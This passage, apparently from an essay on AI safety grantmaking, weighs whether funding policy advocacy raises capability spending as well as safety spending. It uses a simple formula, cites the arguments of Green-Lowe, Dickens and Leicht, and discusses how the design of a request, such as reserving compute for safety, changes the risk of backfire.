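Capping each grant separately would miss harm that builds up across grants. If twenty groups each make the same compute programme 2 percentage points more likely, they could together add 40 points, even though each grant would pass a 3-point limit. Refusing to fund a campaign could be more dangerous than funding it if the programme would probably pass anyway and the campaign is the best chance of adding safety conditions to it. A funder should therefore test inaction against the same limit.

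### The dispute among funders

Funders who prefer research to advocacy reasonably argue that failed research usually wastes only money and time, while failed advocacy can make AI safety a partisan issue, lock in bad rules or help pay for more powerful AI. American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy until it ran out of money, thinks the best policies would clearly do more good than harm and that funders are therefore too cautious. He would make developers of billion-dollar models check with at least one other party, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before release. He estimates that even a strict regime would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. At $1 million per life, he values a 0.1% chance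 of preventing a billion deaths at $1 trillion, which is more than 900 times the regime's annual cost.

Green-Lowe also answers the usual warnings about backfire. He doubts that companies would move abroad, since they already tolerate high rents and taxes to stay near their staff. An audit costs little compared with training a large model, so it would not leave only a few firms in the market. Even if the rules go out of date, they will have given some protection first.

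These replies describe what the rules would do once they were law. They support a positive v_s, but they don't show that a campaign for the rules leaves capability budgets alone. His preferred policies have an advantage here because none of them requires the government to buy computing power, but the Center for AI Policy's own request for a fully funded NAIRR, which used language about competitiveness, lacked that advantage. An evaluator should therefore estimate p_c for each request rather than for the whole organisation.

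Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, accepts that much past advocacy backfired because talking about AI's future importance encouraged people to build it. He thinks this was predictable and avoidable, and that advocates should say AI is risky but stop telling people it is a big deal. This is hard to do, since a technology has to be powerful to threaten human extinction. Green-Lowe estimates that a typical congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so the staffer may remember only that AI is powerful or only that it is risky.

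Dickens still favours more advocacy because no policy passes unless somebody argues for it. He found that peaceful protests tend to raise public support, and infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, though he admits he has no direct evidence. The finding about public support doesn't show what happens to budgets. He also says some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

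He argues that waiting makes sense only if later advocacy would be less likely to backfire. Advocacy is probably less likely to backfire now than it used to be, because many officials have already heard about AI's power from companies, but this doesn't apply to officials who have never thought about it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's top 100 to 1,000 policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and treats this as a reason to hold many more such conversations. But a first conversation probably affects both p_s and p_c more than later ones do.

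Opponents can also raise p_c. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warns that concentrated political spending on AI safety provokes counter-spending, and that opponents can often derail it for a fraction of the cost. In a 2026 Democratic primary in New York, one AI-funded network backed Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety, and another tried to stop him. He lost. Leicht recommends funding many organisations that can succeed or fail independently. That would help against a backlash, but if all of them tell officials that AI will decide which country dominates the world, they share the risk of enlarging capability budgets.

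Funders should apply the formula to research too. Work that makes models easier to understand or more reliable can also make them easier to sell, as the Federation of American Scientists' argument about interpretability implies. A funder who subtracts capability effects when valuing advocacy grants but not research grants will be biased towards research.

### How the design of a request changes p_c

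Asking only for safety money is the simplest way to lower p_c, because it gives officials no compute programme to approve. It does not reduce p_c to zero, since even when Lord Hunt asked for a moratorium, the minister replied that Britain should lead.

A safety-only request can also lose allies. Suppose that in the invented example it cuts p_c from 2 points to 0.2, but also cuts p_s from 10 points to 6 because universities and companies no longer support it. If v_c/v_s is one fifth, the safety-only request is worth $4.3 million of safety spending, compared with $3.2 million for the original. If the ratio is one hundredth, the original is better, at $7.8 million against $4.8 million. The safety-only request is better only if the ratio is above about 0.15, so advocates who think capability spending does little harm have good reason to accept a joint package.

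When advocates support compute, they can ask the government to reserve a share of it for safety research. With equal displacement and no private response, reserving 20% gives a break-even ratio of one quarter, and reserving half gives a ratio of 1. If a 20% reservation has a 50% chance of lasting for the machines' whole life and is otherwise worth nothing, it counts as a 10% reservation, and the ratio falls to one ninth.

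Conditions that reserve computing time for safety are most valuable when the bill funding the compute would pass anyway, because the reserved time is then taken from other projects. But a government that doesn't need advocates' support has less reason to accept their conditions. Advocates therefore have the most bargaining power when their support could decide whether the bill passes, which is also when endorsing it without conditions can do the most harm. The CREATE AI Act, which the AI Policy Network endorsed in 2026, reserves no computing power for safety.

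The wording of a request matters too. In the few experiments available, the safest message presented the race itself as the danger. Advocates can give an official something to fund by explaining how a testing institute would find faults, without claiming that AI will bring enormous wealth. If they need an economic argument, they can say that testing prevents expensive failures, which supports funding the institute more directly than it supports funding a new supercomputer.

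Some packages trade away safety without funding any compute. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published as a draft in 2026, would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthen the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development. According to Leicht, prominent safety groups rejected the draft because they expected a better deal later and had allies who would never accept the trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thought the safety gains were real and the draft deserved more serious attention. The formula would count no capability spending in this package, so an evaluator would have to subtract the value of the lost state laws separately.
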